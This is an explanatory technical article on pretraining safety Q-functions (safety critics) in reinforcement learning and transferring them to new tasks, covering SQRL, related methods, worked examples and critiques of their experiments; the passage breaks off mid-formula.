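# Pretraining Safety Q-Functions and Transferring Them to New Tasks

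## What a safety Q-function predicts and why it is trained in advance

A safety Q-function, or safety critic, is a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a later failure. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, to make failures rarer. A robot learning to run will fall many times, but it can avoid some of those falls if a critic predicts which steps lead to them. The critic needs examples of falls to learn from, so researchers have tried training it beforehand, in a simulator or on an easier task where falls do little damage, and then transferring it to the task where they do more damage.

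### States, actions and Q-functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts on an environment in discrete time steps. At each step it observes a *state*, such as the positions and speeds of a walking robot's joints, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the probability of each possible next state. The agent also receives *rewards*, numbers that measure its progress on the task. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, typically a probability distribution over actions for every state. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected *return*, which is the sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

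Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, state the assumption behind this model, which is that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. This is why a function of only the current state and action can make predictions.

A Q-function, Q(s,a), gives the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. This value is specific to the policy, because future rewards depend on future actions (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). It satisfies the Bellman equation, under which the value now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value one step later. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives temporal-difference learning from this equation. The agent takes a step, observes the reward and the next state, and moves its old estimate towards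 the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

### Replacing the reward with a failure signal

A safety critic is a Q-function trained on a failure signal instead of a reward. The signal is an indicator, I(s), which equals 1 in unsafe states and 0 in all others. SQRL, the method introduced in *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach et al., 2020), pretrains such a critic and reuses it on a new task. The paper argues that it is easy to tell when a robot has fallen or dropped an object, but much harder to specify in advance which combinations of posture and speed will end in a fall. A badly chosen rule can also bias or slow the learning. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) similarly argues that a yes-or-no label is easier to supply than a graded cost, and that the critic can propagate the failure signal back to the states that precede a failure.

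Both groups end the episode (one run of the task) at the first failure, and both train the critic to satisfy the same equation:

Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′,a′)]

If the current state is a failure, I(s) is 1, the second term is 0 and the value is 1. If the state is safe, the first term is 0 and the value is γ times the expected value at the next step. The expectation E averages over the next state s′, which comes from the dynamics, and the next action a′, which comes from the policy. γ is the safety discount, which is separate from the discount on rewards. The factor (1 − I(s)) ensures that an episode contributes at most one failure, so the value stays between 0 and 1.

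With γ = 1, the value is the probability that the policy will ever fail after this action. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this by noting that an episode's total cost is 1 if it ends in failure and 0 otherwise, so its expected total cost is the probability of failure. With γ below 1, the value is the sum over all future steps k of γ^k times the probability of failing exactly k steps ahead.

Keeping a second function has advantages over adding a large penalty to the reward, which would also discourage failure. Geibel and Wysotzki object that a penalty leaves the size of the remaining risk unknown, so nobody can set a limit on it. They also find a penalty inappropriate in some cases. For example, the return of a chemical plant is its yield, and an explosion that kills people should not be treated as a reduction in yield. The second function may also help with transfer because the task reward does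 not appear in its equation, so a critic trained while the agent pursued one goal has some chance of being useful when the agent pursues another.

The critic is a neural network. Srinivasan and colleagues train it on recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the next action, to minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. A classifier trained on the labels would only recognise failures at a single time step. With the equation, the network first learns that states just before a fall are bad, then that the states before those are somewhat bad, and so on, with the predicted danger decreasing slightly at each step back.

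### How far ahead the critic warns

The weakening affects which actions the agent rejects. If an action is certain to lead to a failure k steps ahead, applying the equation k times gives it a score of γ^k. Suppose the agent rejects every action that scores above a risk threshold of 0.1. Srinivasan and colleagues use this threshold and a safety discount of 0.7 by default.

| Steps until certain failure | Score with γ = 0.7 | Score with γ = 0.99 |
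|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.970 |
| 6 | 0.118 | 0.941 |
| 7 | 0.082 | 0.932 |
| 50 | below 0.001 | 0.605 |
| 230 | below 0.001 | 0.099 |

With a threshold of 0.1 and γ = 0.7, the agent rejects an action that leads to certain failure six steps ahead but allows one that leads to certain failure seven steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, the same threshold rejects actions that lead to certain failure up to 229 steps ahead. The threshold therefore does not limit the chance of failure to 10 percent. At γ = 0.7, it also allows an action with a 14 percent chance of failure at the next step, because 0.7 × 0.14 is just under 0.1.

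A high discount can help with this problem, but it can also make the critic reject every action. If a robot has a 1 percent chance of falling at every step, whatever it does, it has about a 99 percent chance of falling during a 500-step episode. The equation gives each of its actions a score of about 0.02 when γ is 0.7 and about 0.50 when γ is 0.99. At a threshold of 0.1, the critic with the lower discount approves every action and the other approves none. Thananjeyan and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they plotted their critics for simulated navigation tasks. A higher discount made the predicted risk rise earlier and more gradually on the way to an obstacle, which is useful, but too high a discount spread the risk over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

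They chose discounts between 0.5 and 0.85 and thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35, tuning the two together for each task. By the γ^k arithmetic, those pairs give warnings of certain failure between two and eight steps ahead, which helps only if the agent can still avoid the failure at that point. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, call a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee to avoid damage from there. In their simplified simulation of a gas turbine, many states that looked fine by their current reward were already supercritical.

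### Whose failures the critic predicts

An action's risk depends on the policy that the agent follows afterwards, because a′ comes from that policy. For example, a step might take a robot to a ledge, where it will either step off and fail or walk away to permanent safety. With γ = 0.7, the first step scores 0.49 times the probability that the policy steps off. A careful policy that steps off 2 percent of the time gives a score of about 0.01, while a policy that chooses between the two with equal probability gives 0.245. At a threshold of 0.1, the agent would accept the first step under the careful policy and refuse it under the random one.

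A safety critic's predictions depend on the policy that chooses the later actions, which complicates pretraining. The critic needs training data that includes varied and dangerous behaviour, and this is easiest to collect from an unskilled policy early in its training. But Srinivasan and colleagues warn that such data can make the critic too pessimistic, because cautious actions look dangerous when reckless ones followed them. The problem returns when a new task gives the agent a new policy, because the old critic still predicts the previous policy's failures.

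### Failing first, somewhere else

An untrained critic cannot identify danger, and an agent that trains it on the job has to produce the failures it learns from. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that "learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states". Thananjeyan and colleagues cite the number of violations needed to learn constraints as a reason for using data collected beforehand. A standard constrained learning algorithm does not solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) note that a widely used one, SAC-Lagrangian, reaches a safe policy only at the end of training and may be unsafe until then. They conclude that training without violations requires some prior knowledge.

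Pretraining supplies that knowledge in two phases. In the source setting, the agent explores, fails and trains the critic. In the target task, it learns something new while the pretrained critic restrains it. Failures still happen, but they happen earlier, in a setting where people have decided to tolerate them. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest pretraining in a simulator, on a robot that moves slowly or has a human standing by, or from existing records of accidents. For one of their navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues caused failures deliberately. They repeatedly placed the agent at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle, which gave them 8,000 recorded steps, 455 of them with a violation.

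Estimating danger separately from reward predates this two-phase scheme. In work first published in 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki adapted Q-learning to maximise return while keeping the probability of reaching an "error state" below a user-set limit. Hans and colleagues learned a safety function that estimated the worst future reward, and paired it with a backup policy that returned the system to safe states. Srinivasan and colleagues observe that neither group tried to transfer the learned safety to a task with a different reward or different dynamics.

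### What can change between the two phases

- The reward is the easiest thing to change, since the critic's equation does not contain it. Srinivasan and colleagues pretrain a four-legged robot to run at 0.3 metres per second and then ask for 0.4. Yang and colleagues go further and leave the task reward out of the source setting altogether. A new reward still affects safety indirectly, because it pulls the policy towards different actions.

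- The starting states can differ too. They are also absent from the equation, but they influence which situations the agent runs into, and so they bear on coverage: the extent to which the pretraining data contain the states and actions of the target task. Outside that coverage the critic's output is an extrapolation.

- A change in the dynamics goes straight into the prediction, through s′. In one of the experiments of Srinivasan and colleagues the robot's feet have 25 percent more friction in the target task. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, consider some such shift inevitable in most practical applications.

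- The observations may not match. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that knows its own position and that of a threat, and in the target task also has to take account of a goal. Their solution is a mapping that strips the extra information before the old policy receives the state. For the safety argument to hold, any two target states that the mapping merges must have the same expected cost for every action under every policy, a strong condition. Zubia and colleagues add that even a perfect mapping of this kind leaves open whether the source and target dynamics resemble each other.

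- What counts as failure could change as well, and here the published methods are cautious. Srinivasan and colleagues keep I(s) identical in both phases, which makes sense: a critic trained on falls has no labels for collisions. Yang and colleagues allow the tolerated amount of cost to differ, provided that the source setting is at least as strict as the target.

The set of available actions stays fixed in all three of these papers.

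### How to measure a safe transfer

The simplest measure is cumulative violations, the number of failures over the whole target task. An agent can keep that number low by attempting nothing, so some papers relate it to the number of successes. Thananjeyan and colleagues divide cumulative successes by cumulative violations, after adding 1 to each to avoid dividing by zero. Higher is better, and an agent with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10. An agent that never succeeds and never fails scores 1, the same as an agent with 50 successes and 50 violations, so it helps to see both counts as well as the ratio.

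The other measures come from transfer learning, the study of how experience on one task speeds up learning on another. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) surveys the field for reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues adapted the measures to safety, in a setting slightly different from the one above. In their setting, each step can incur a cost, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost stays within a budget, so an episode may contain a few unsafe actions. A critic trained on these costs predicts an expected total rather than a probability.

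Safety jump-start compares an agent that uses transferred knowledge with one that learns from scratch, at the very start of the target task. The 2023 and 2025 papers define it differently, with opposite signs. Yang and colleagues measure how much closer to the budget the transferred agent begins, so larger is better. Zubia and colleagues take the transferred agent's cost on its first trajectory, subtract the cost of the agent that starts from scratch, and divide by the latter, so a negative value means the transferred agent starts out safer. They count any cost below the budget as equal to the budget, so an agent gets no credit for being safer than required. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent that starts from scratch incurs a cost of 40. A transferred agent with a cost of 20 has a jump-start of −0.5. One with a cost of 6 counts as 10 and has −0.75. One with a cost of 60, which the transfer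 has made worse, has +0.5. The relative version is more useful for comparing environments with different cost scales.

A first trajectory can be lucky, or be followed by worse ones. The time to safety therefore measures how long the agent takes to become safe and remain so. Zubia and colleagues define it as the first trajectory from which every later one stays within the budget. They report the time for the agent that starts from scratch minus the time for the transferred agent, so a positive difference means that the transfer helped.

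An agent can score well on all of these safety measures and still be useless. Zubia and colleagues point out that in many environments, an agent that does nothing is safe under any dynamics but learns nothing about the task. Like Yang and colleagues, they therefore define two corresponding measures for reward. The return jump-start compares how well the agents perform at the start, and the time to optimum compares how long they take to reach their best performance.

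## SQRL: pretraining a safety critic and reusing it on a new task

SQRL (*safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning*) gave this two-phase scheme its standard form. Srinivasan and colleagues pretrain a policy together with the safety critic, then use both in the target task. The method builds on earlier robotics work in which a separate policy returned the robot to its starting states when a learned value function fell too low. SQRL needs no separate policy because it filters out dangerous actions before the robot takes them and picks others.

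### Masking a policy

SQRL filters actions by masking. Given a policy π and a risk threshold ε, the masked policy π̄ is

π̄(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) if Q(s,a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

The symbol ∝ means that the remaining probabilities are scaled up proportionally to add up to 1. Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the critic scores them 0.25, 0.06 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.1, the first action is excluded and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

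Masking later actions also makes earlier ones safer. Srinivasan and colleagues want a critic that predicts the masked policy's failures, because that policy will act in the target task. But the mask comes from the critic, so pretraining has to alternate between improving the critic and improving the mask.

### Pretraining the policy and the critic

SQRL trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that adds α·H to the reward at each step. H is the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions, and α sets the weight of this bonus. The bonus keeps the agent trying different actions for longer, including dangerous ones, which provide examples needed to train the critic. Srinivasan and colleagues write that any other algorithm that can learn from stored data would work if it explores enough. They also say that their ablations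 (experiments that remove one part of a method) confirm the benefit of this exploration, but none of the ablations they describe turns off the entropy bonus.

Each round of pretraining has two halves, according to the paper's pseudocode. In the first, the unmasked policy acts in the source environment, and SAC updates it after every step, along with two Q-functions that predict reward. The agent can fail as often as it likes, and each failure sends it back to a starting state. In the second half, the masked policy runs several complete episodes and the safety critic trains on them. The steps from the first half go into a large buffer, and the masked episodes go into a smaller one that holds recent behaviour. (The main text differs slightly, in that the masked policy collects the data for the policy's updates as well.)

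The smaller buffer keeps old, reckless behaviour out of the critic's data. Suppose a robot leans over slightly while turning. Early in training, it fell at the next time step after half of these leans, because it followed them with wild movements. Now it falls after 2 percent of them. A buffer with equal amounts of old and new experience would give a fall rate of 26 percent. With a safety discount of 0.7, the lean would score about 0.18, and a threshold of 0.1 would rule it out. Recent experience alone would give a score of 0.014, so the lean would be allowed.

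Srinivasan and colleagues also have the agent choose borderline actions during the masked episodes. At each step it samples actions until it finds one that the critic scores just under the threshold. If the threshold is 0.1 and an action scored 0.09 keeps leading to falls, the critic has underestimated the risk and can learn where the real boundary lies. An action scored 0.001 usually just confirms the critic's prediction. This procedure is better at correcting scores that are too low than scores that are too high. If a safe action is mistakenly scored 0.3, the masked policy will normally avoid it, so the critic gets no direct evidence of the error. The critic can still improve by generalising from similar actions that the agent did try.

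### Whose failures the trained critic predicts

In theory, the next actions in the critic's equation should come from the masked policy. In an appendix, Srinivasan and colleagues explain that their implementation samples them from the unmasked policy instead, because early in training the critic predicts that most actions will fail. A mask based on those predictions would reject most of the safe actions, including ones the agent needs to earn reward.

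This can change which actions the critic approves. Suppose an action leads to a state where the policy picks a dangerous action (score 0.7) 20 percent of the time and a fairly safe one (score 0.05) the rest of the time. The average score under the unmasked policy is 0.18, so with a discount of 0.7 the earlier action scores 0.126. The masked policy never picks the dangerous action, so the earlier action scores only 0.035. At a threshold of 0.1, the critic rejects the earlier action in the first case and approves it in the second.

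The critic therefore estimates how often the agent would fail if nothing restrained it afterwards, even though the mask will restrain it. As long as the scores are roughly right, this makes the critic too cautious. The case for the small buffer is also weaker if the critic samples the next action from the current policy. An old step still records correctly how the environment responded, so much of the old policy's recklessness disappears from the critic's predictions anyway. Srinivasan and colleagues justify the buffer on practical grounds, saying recent episodes seemed to give better estimates.

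### Setting the threshold and the discount

The risk threshold and the safety discount largely determine how cautious the final agent is, and good values vary between environments. Finding them takes trial and error, and settings that are too lenient cause falls. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore tune both during pretraining, where falls are acceptable, and keep the values that perform best there. Their navigation task uses a discount of 0.65 instead of the default 0.7, which shortens the warning of certain failure from six steps to five at the default threshold of 0.1.

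The weakness of this approach is that the best values for the source setting may not be best for the target task. A threshold that suits a slow walk could be too strict for a run, which may require the robot to be a little less stable. But checking this on the target task would cause the falls that the method is supposed to prevent.

### Acting and learning in the target task

The agent begins the target task with the pretrained policy, the pretrained critic and an empty replay buffer. At every step it samples k candidate actions from its policy and discards those the critic scores above the threshold. It then picks one of the rest at random, favouring actions more likely under the policy. If five candidates score 0.03, 0.08, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.40 and the threshold is 0.1, it chooses between the first two. Because the candidates already come from the policy, weighting them by likelihood again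 makes the agent favour its most likely actions more than the definition of masking requires.

If no candidate passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest score, so it can still take an action that fails the threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues saw that these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot but also kept it from earning much reward for the rest of the episode. How often an agent needs them depends partly on k, which the paper's hyperparameter tables don't list. If 30 percent of a policy's actions are acceptable, three samples will all be unacceptable about 34 percent of the time, and ten samples about 3 percent of the time.

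Masking changes what the robot does without changing what the policy proposes. A policy that learned only from the new reward could drift towards dangerous actions and leave the mask with few alternatives. SQRL therefore adds a penalty to the policy's learning objective, which becomes

reward + entropy bonus + ν · (ε − Q(s,b)).

Here b is an action sampled from the unmasked policy in a state s that the masked policy reached. The penalty therefore depends on what the policy would have done without the mask, while the reward depends on the action the robot carried out. ν is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight adjusted during training. It grows when the average risk of the proposed actions is above ε, which makes safety count for more against reward, and shrinks when the average is below ε.

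The penalty controls only the average risk, so it cannot replace the mask. If a policy proposes an action with a score of 0.01 nine times out of ten and an action with a score of 0.8 otherwise, its average risk is 0.089. This satisfies a threshold of 0.1, so only the mask stops the riskier action.

### Does the critic keep learning?

The paper is inconsistent about whether the critic changes during the target task. In their review of earlier work, Srinivasan and colleagues say that their safety layer can "adapt in parallel with a fine-tuned policy". A corollary in the appendix also assumes a critic that is correct for each new version of the policy. But the pseudocode for fine-tuning on the target task updates only the policy, α and ν, and doesn't set up the buffer of masked episodes that the critic was trained on during pretraining.

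The missing line isn't conclusive, because the pseudocode also omits the updates to the Q-functions that predict reward, which SAC requires. The missing buffer is better evidence. The description of fine-tuning also refers throughout to the pretrained critic, so the most natural reading is that SQRL keeps the critic frozen. If so, the critic's predictions still reflect the policy and dynamics of the source setting.

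Srinivasan and colleagues also compared versions of SQRL with and without "online training of the safety critic" on a walking robot. This ablation probably compares two ways of pretraining, because the figure's caption places the online training in the pretraining phase, and elsewhere in the appendix "online" describes the small buffer of recent episodes. With online training, the robot fell less often on average during pretraining and earned much more reward in the target task, which they attribute to a less pessimistic critic. If the ablation does compare pretraining methods, it is good evidence for using fresh data, since a critic that learned from recent behaviour in the source setting restricted the agent less in the target task.

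### The experiments

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated environments, with two versions of the second.

| Environment | Source setting | Target task | Failure | Steps per episode | Pretraining steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation between lava pits | Reach a fixed goal | No change described | Falling into lava | 30 | 50,000 |
| Minitaur, faster speed | Run at 0.3 m/s | Run at 0.4 m/s | Falling over | 500 | 500,000 |
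| Minitaur, more friction | Normal foot friction | 25% more foot friction | Falling over | 500 | 500,000 |
| Cube rotation | Turn a cube by 90° | Turn it by 135° | Dropping the cube | 100 | 1,000,000 |

In the navigation environment, a narrow bridge leads straight to the goal between two pits of lava. Random noise disturbs every action, so even an agent that steers well can fall in. The longer route around the pits is safe. Every method learned to reach the goal, but Srinivasan and colleagues found that only SQRL was safe while learning, falling about 1 percent of the time. They don't describe any difference between the source and target versions of this environment. The result shows that a pretrained critic can make an agent safer while it learns, but it is weak evidence that the critic transfers to a new task.

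The Minitaur is a small four-legged robot. When it had to run faster, the SQRL agent fell around 5 percent of the time during learning, while plain SAC, which has no safety critic, fell about three times as often. SQRL also learned faster and more steadily. Plain SAC's performance dropped sharply several times during training, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute mostly to its exploring new policies, some of them unsafe. A fall ends the episode, so the robot also loses all the reward it could have earned in the remaining steps. Avoiding falls and earning reward therefore largely go together in this environment, which favours a method that is good at avoiding falls.

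The friction version matters more for transfer because it changes the dynamics. Srinivasan and colleagues say it shows that SQRL still works after such a change, but they give no separate failure rate for it in the text. They also report that a SQRL agent could learn safely when the simulator randomised the foot friction and the masses of the body and legs, and suggest that this could help with moving from simulation to a real robot. But learning under varied physics is a different test from meeting one unexpected change, because the agent can experience the variation during training.

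For cube rotation, the agent controls a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 joints. In pretraining it learns to turn a cube by a quarter turn in one of four directions, and the target task adds another eighth of a turn. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but plain SAC performed the task better, with more drops. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the critic can be too cautious here. Turning the cube further may require riskier movements than the critic learned to accept, or the critic may have overestimated the danger from the start because it was trained on the unmasked policy's actions. The researchers don't test either explanation.

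SQRL reduced failures more consistently than it improved task performance. It helped on the Minitaur, made little difference in the navigation environment, where every method did well, and performed worse than plain SAC on the cube.

### The other methods

Srinivasan and colleagues gave every method the same two phases of training. This is important because an agent that started the target task untrained would fall more often than SQRL just because it couldn't walk yet. Apart from plain SAC, they compared SQRL with four methods designed for safety:

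- Worst-case policy gradients learn a distribution over possible returns and optimise the predicted worst case.
- Ensemble SAC trains ten critics and uses their predictions to form a conservative estimate of the return.
- Constrained policy optimisation adds a penalty for violating a constraint to the policy's objective.
- An adaptation of Geibel and Wysotzki's risk-sensitive Q-learning starts from SQRL's pretrained policy and uses the safety critic's estimate as a penalty in learning.

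The first two rely on caution about the return and do not predict failure separately. On the target task, SQRL had significantly fewer failures than either.

The comparison with plain SAC shows what the safety critic contributes over both phases together, but not how much of the benefit comes from restraining the agent in the target task. Srinivasan and colleagues report that SQRL already failed less and could perform better during pretraining, so it may have started the target task with a better policy than plain SAC did. That head start could explain some of the difference in falls. A cleaner test would give two agents the same pretrained policy and let only one use the critic.

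The adaptation of Geibel and Wysotzki's method is the closest comparison, since it shares SQRL's policy and critic but uses the risk estimate differently. If it falls more often than SQRL, that would suggest that filtering actions works better than penalising them, but the text gives no failure rate for this method. The experiments also don't include a version of SQRL with only the mask or only the Lagrange penalty, so we can't tell which of the two contributes more.

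### Trading safety for speed

The threshold is supposed to let people choose how much risk an agent takes. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this in the navigation environment after doubling the noise in the agent's actions from 0.1 to 0.2. The agent took the long way around the lava with a threshold of 0.05 and went straight between the pits with a threshold of 0.2. It behaved the same way in repeated trials.

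Raising the threshold makes the agent accept a higher chance of falling and gives it less warning. If the discount stayed at 0.65, a threshold of 0.05 would reject actions that lead to certain failure up to six steps later, while a threshold of 0.2 would reject only those that lead to it up to three steps later.

### How far the transfer went

The target tasks differed only slightly from the source settings. The Minitaur had to run a third faster or handle a quarter more friction, and the hand had to turn the cube 50% farther. The robot's body stayed the same. Training the Minitaur's critic at 0.3 metres per second will have covered many of the postures that lead to a fall at 0.4. These experiments don't show whether the critic would help with jumping or climbing stairs.

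The experiments were also all in simulation. Srinivasan and colleagues name manipulation with real robots as future work, along with handling states and actions unlike those in the critic's training data. They prove that masked policies stay below the risk threshold, but the proof assumes that the critic is accurate and that the pretraining data cover whatever the agent encounters later. They say their experiments don't rely on those assumptions.

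The failure rates above are for the target task and exclude falls during pretraining. On the Minitaur, 500,000 steps of pretraining take at least 1,000 episodes of up to 500 steps each, and more if falls end some early. This is easy to run in a simulator but would be a serious burden on a physical robot, even at a slow speed with somebody standing by.

### SQRL as a baseline in later work

Other researchers have since compared their methods with SQRL, but often with a version that leaves out the transfer. Thananjeyan and colleagues implemented a version that combines a Lagrangian penalty with a filter that resamples from the policy until an action passes the threshold. It gets its early examples of failure from recorded violations and does not train on an easier task first. Their description also omits the original's rule for what to do when no candidate passes.

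*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses this code to test SQRL on four simulated robots that learn to move forward. The paper's own method, which uses a learned dynamics model to anticipate failures, performed as well or better with far fewer violations. But each robot learned only one task, so the results provide little evidence about how well SQRL transfers safety to a new task.

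Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, tested how accurate the critic's predictions are when conditions change, which the original experiments left out. They trained a critic with SQRL's objective but on data collected beforehand, so they tested the type of critic and not the whole SQRL algorithm. They measured how well it told safe attempts at a task from unsafe ones using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe attempts the critic flags and the share of safe attempts it lets through. Guessing scores 0.5.

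In a simulated task where a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, the critic's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 under familiar conditions to 0.66 when Shithil and Liu changed the task's visual appearance and configuration. In a task where a physical arm plugged in a USB connector, it fell from 0.70 to 0.58 when they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. Both kinds of error became more common. In the block task, the share of unsafe attempts the critic caught fell from 77 to 61 percent, and the share of safe attempts it let through fell from 93 to 71 percent. In a third task, moving a nut onto a peg in simulation, its balanced accuracy was 0.52 even under familiar conditions, which is hardly better than guessing.

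An inaccurate critic can still prevent some failures. While learning the USB task, the physical arm averaged 35 unsafe events per three-hour session with this critic, compared with 56 for the same kind of learning without any safety filter. The final success rates were similar, at 68 percent with the critic and 71 percent without a filter. The reduction in unsafe events can't be attributed to the critic alone, because Shithil and Liu paired it with a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations, which took over whenever the critic rated an action as too risky.

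## Learning safety from earlier tasks, reward-free exploration and curricula

SQRL learns about danger from labelled failures in a source setting that resembles the target task. Some researchers have instead compared tasks that the agent had already solved and looked for actions that were bad in all of them. Others trained a safe policy before the target task was chosen, or arranged the training so that the agent met danger gradually or under supervision. Of these alternatives, only the comparison of earlier tasks gives the agent a Q-function that restrains it later, while the others provide a policy or a training schedule.

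### Actions that were bad in every earlier task

Suppose a robot has learned to reach several places in a building. It has a separate Q-function for each destination, and all of them assign a low value to driving into a wall. *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues, 2019) extracts what these Q-functions have in common and stores it in a new Q-function, called a prior. The tasks must share the same states, actions and dynamics, and differ only in their rewards.

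For each of N solved tasks, they score how much worse an action is than the best one available:

w_i(s,a) = | (Q_i(s,a) − max Q_i(s,·)) / max Q_i(s,·) |

The best action scores 0. To measure how far the tasks agree, they turn the N scores into weights that add up to 1, and calculate the normalised entropy H of those weights:

w′_i = e^(w_i) / Σ_j e^(w_j)

H = −Σ_i w′_i log w′_i / log N

H is 1 if every task gives the action the same score and approaches 0 if one score dwarfs the others. An action counts as consistently undesirable if its mean score multiplied by H exceeds a threshold t. Karimpanal and colleagues then give it a pseudo-reward:

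r_P = Σ_i w′_i · [Q_i(s,a) − γ max Q_i(s′,·)]

The bracketed term solves the Bellman equation for the reward. If a Q-function is accurate, subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of the action gives the reward the agent received, where γ is here the ordinary reward discount. Pseudo-rewards stay between −1 and 1, and every action below the threshold gets 0. Ordinary Q-learning on these pseudo-rewards produces the prior, Q_P. It can use the steps the agent takes while learning a new task, so it needs no extra interaction with the environment.

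The first experiment in the paper uses a grid in which reaching the goal earns 1, hitting an obstacle costs 1 and leaves the agent where it was, and any other move costs 0.1. The discount is 0.95 and t is 0.35. Imagine an agent on this grid with a wall to its west, goal A three moves to the north and goal B five moves to the south. Ignoring the noise in its movements, the calculation gives:

| Action | Score in task A | Score in task B | Mean | H | Mean × H | Pseudo-reward |
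|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West, into the wall | 1.46 | 2.30 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 1.66 | −1 |
| North, towards A | 0 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0 |

The method identifies the collision and recovers its exact penalty. It assigns no penalty to the step north, although that step is a mistake for an agent heading to B.

When the agent learns a new task, the prior restricts its exploratory actions. With probability ρ (0.95 in the grid), the agent checks whether the proposed action's value under Q_P is at least the average for that state. If it isn't, the agent draws another action at random. The filter doesn't apply when the agent chooses the action it currently believes is best, unlike SQRL's mask, which applies to every action.

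Karimpanal and colleagues also derive how much the filter helps. If a state has |A| actions, U of them unsafe, and the prior recognises an unsafe action with probability C, the chance of an unsafe exploratory action is the chance under purely random exploration multiplied by

1 − ρ(|A|·C − U) / (|A| − U).

If one of four actions is unsafe, a perfect prior leaves 5 percent of the original risk, and a prior that is right 80 percent of the time leaves about 30 percent. But in this theorem, an action is unsafe if it is below average under a correctly learned prior, whether or not it leads to failure.

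### Undesirable is not the same as unsafe

The method needs no failure indicator, but the grid's rewards already contain one, since they subtract 1 for every collision. If hitting the wall in the example lowered the reward by only 0.1, like any other move, it would just waste a step. The mean score for hitting the wall would be about 0.23, below both the threshold and the score of the harmless step north. The prior would then contain no warning about walls. An agent can therefore learn about danger from earlier tasks only if danger reduced its reward in those tasks.

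The method can also make the opposite mistake. If goal B is seven moves away instead of five, the step north scores 0 in task A and 1.05 in task B. The product is then 0.43, so the method labels the step as consistently undesirable even though it is ideal for one of the two tasks. H is supposed to prevent this, but it is still 0.83 because the weights don't become very unequal until the scores are far apart.

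The pseudo-reward makes the error less severe, since the step receives only −0.1. Beside a wall, the −1 for the collision lowers the average enough for the step to pass the filter. On open floor, judging by the immediate pseudo-rewards, the same step falls below the average, so the agent will usually avoid it when exploring. Because the filter compares actions with their average, it also rejects at least one action in every state where the values differ, even if none of the actions is dangerous.

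Dividing by the best value causes another problem when that value is near zero. Nine moves from a goal on this grid, the best value is about −0.01, so hitting a wall there scores about 100 in that task. H then falls to almost 0, and the method can fail to select the collision. These calculations are idealised and may make the method look worse than it was in practice. Most of the actions picked out by the prior that Karimpanal and colleagues learned did lead to collisions in their grid.

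### How well the prior worked

In the 21-by-24-cell grid, the agent learned four goals and then a fifth. Over ten trials, adding the prior to two existing learning algorithms reduced collisions and improved early performance. A competing method that started from a known safe policy was slightly better at first but hardly improved afterwards.

Karimpanal and colleagues then tested their method in two environments where the agent uses neural networks. In one, the agent had to cross an island without stepping into water. With a prior from four earlier tasks, it stepped into water less often and learned faster than three standard algorithms. In the other, a simulated robot with a continuous range of actions had to reach a goal among 12 hazards. The agent sampled 100 actions at a time and applied the filter to those. The prior again improved both safety and learning. A constrained algorithm that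 received an explicit signal for each violation was much safer, but it learned the task poorly. There were only three trials. This result is a reason to use a failure signal if one is available.

All these tests changed the goal and kept the map. Karimpanal and colleagues also altered the grid in four ways and used the old prior as the starting point for learning a new one. This reduced the initial prediction error in the three maps where they had added or removed obstacles. In the fourth, where they had shifted most obstacles two cells up and to the right, it slightly increased the error. They conclude that the prior transfers to some extent but not in general. They did not report how many collisions an agent would have while relying on the old prior in a changed map. Learning a new prior also requires Q-functions from solved tasks, so a changed map presumably means solving some tasks again.

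### Exploring safely before the task is known

Yang and colleagues train a policy, called the guide, in a source setting that has safety costs but no task reward. The guide later helps a second policy, the student, learn the target task.

An agent can stay safe by doing nothing, so the guide needs an incentive to move. Yang and colleagues first rewarded the guide for the entropy of its policy, so that it would vary its actions. This guide was safe but stayed within a small area, because varied actions don't necessarily take an agent far. An agent that steps left or right at random for 100 steps typically ends up only about ten steps from where it began.

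Yang and colleagues therefore added a bonus equal to the expected distance between the current state and the next one, which in their experiments is how far the robot moves in one time step. They acknowledge that the bonus doesn't directly reward visiting new places, and that a robot could collect it by driving in circles. In practice, though, they found that larger steps and a varied policy together led to much wider exploration. They train the guide with SAC-Lagrangian, which maximises the bonus and the entropy while keeping the expected cost within a budget.

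In the target task, the guide stays fixed and influences the student in two ways. One is imitation. The student's reward becomes

r + β · log π_guide(a|s),

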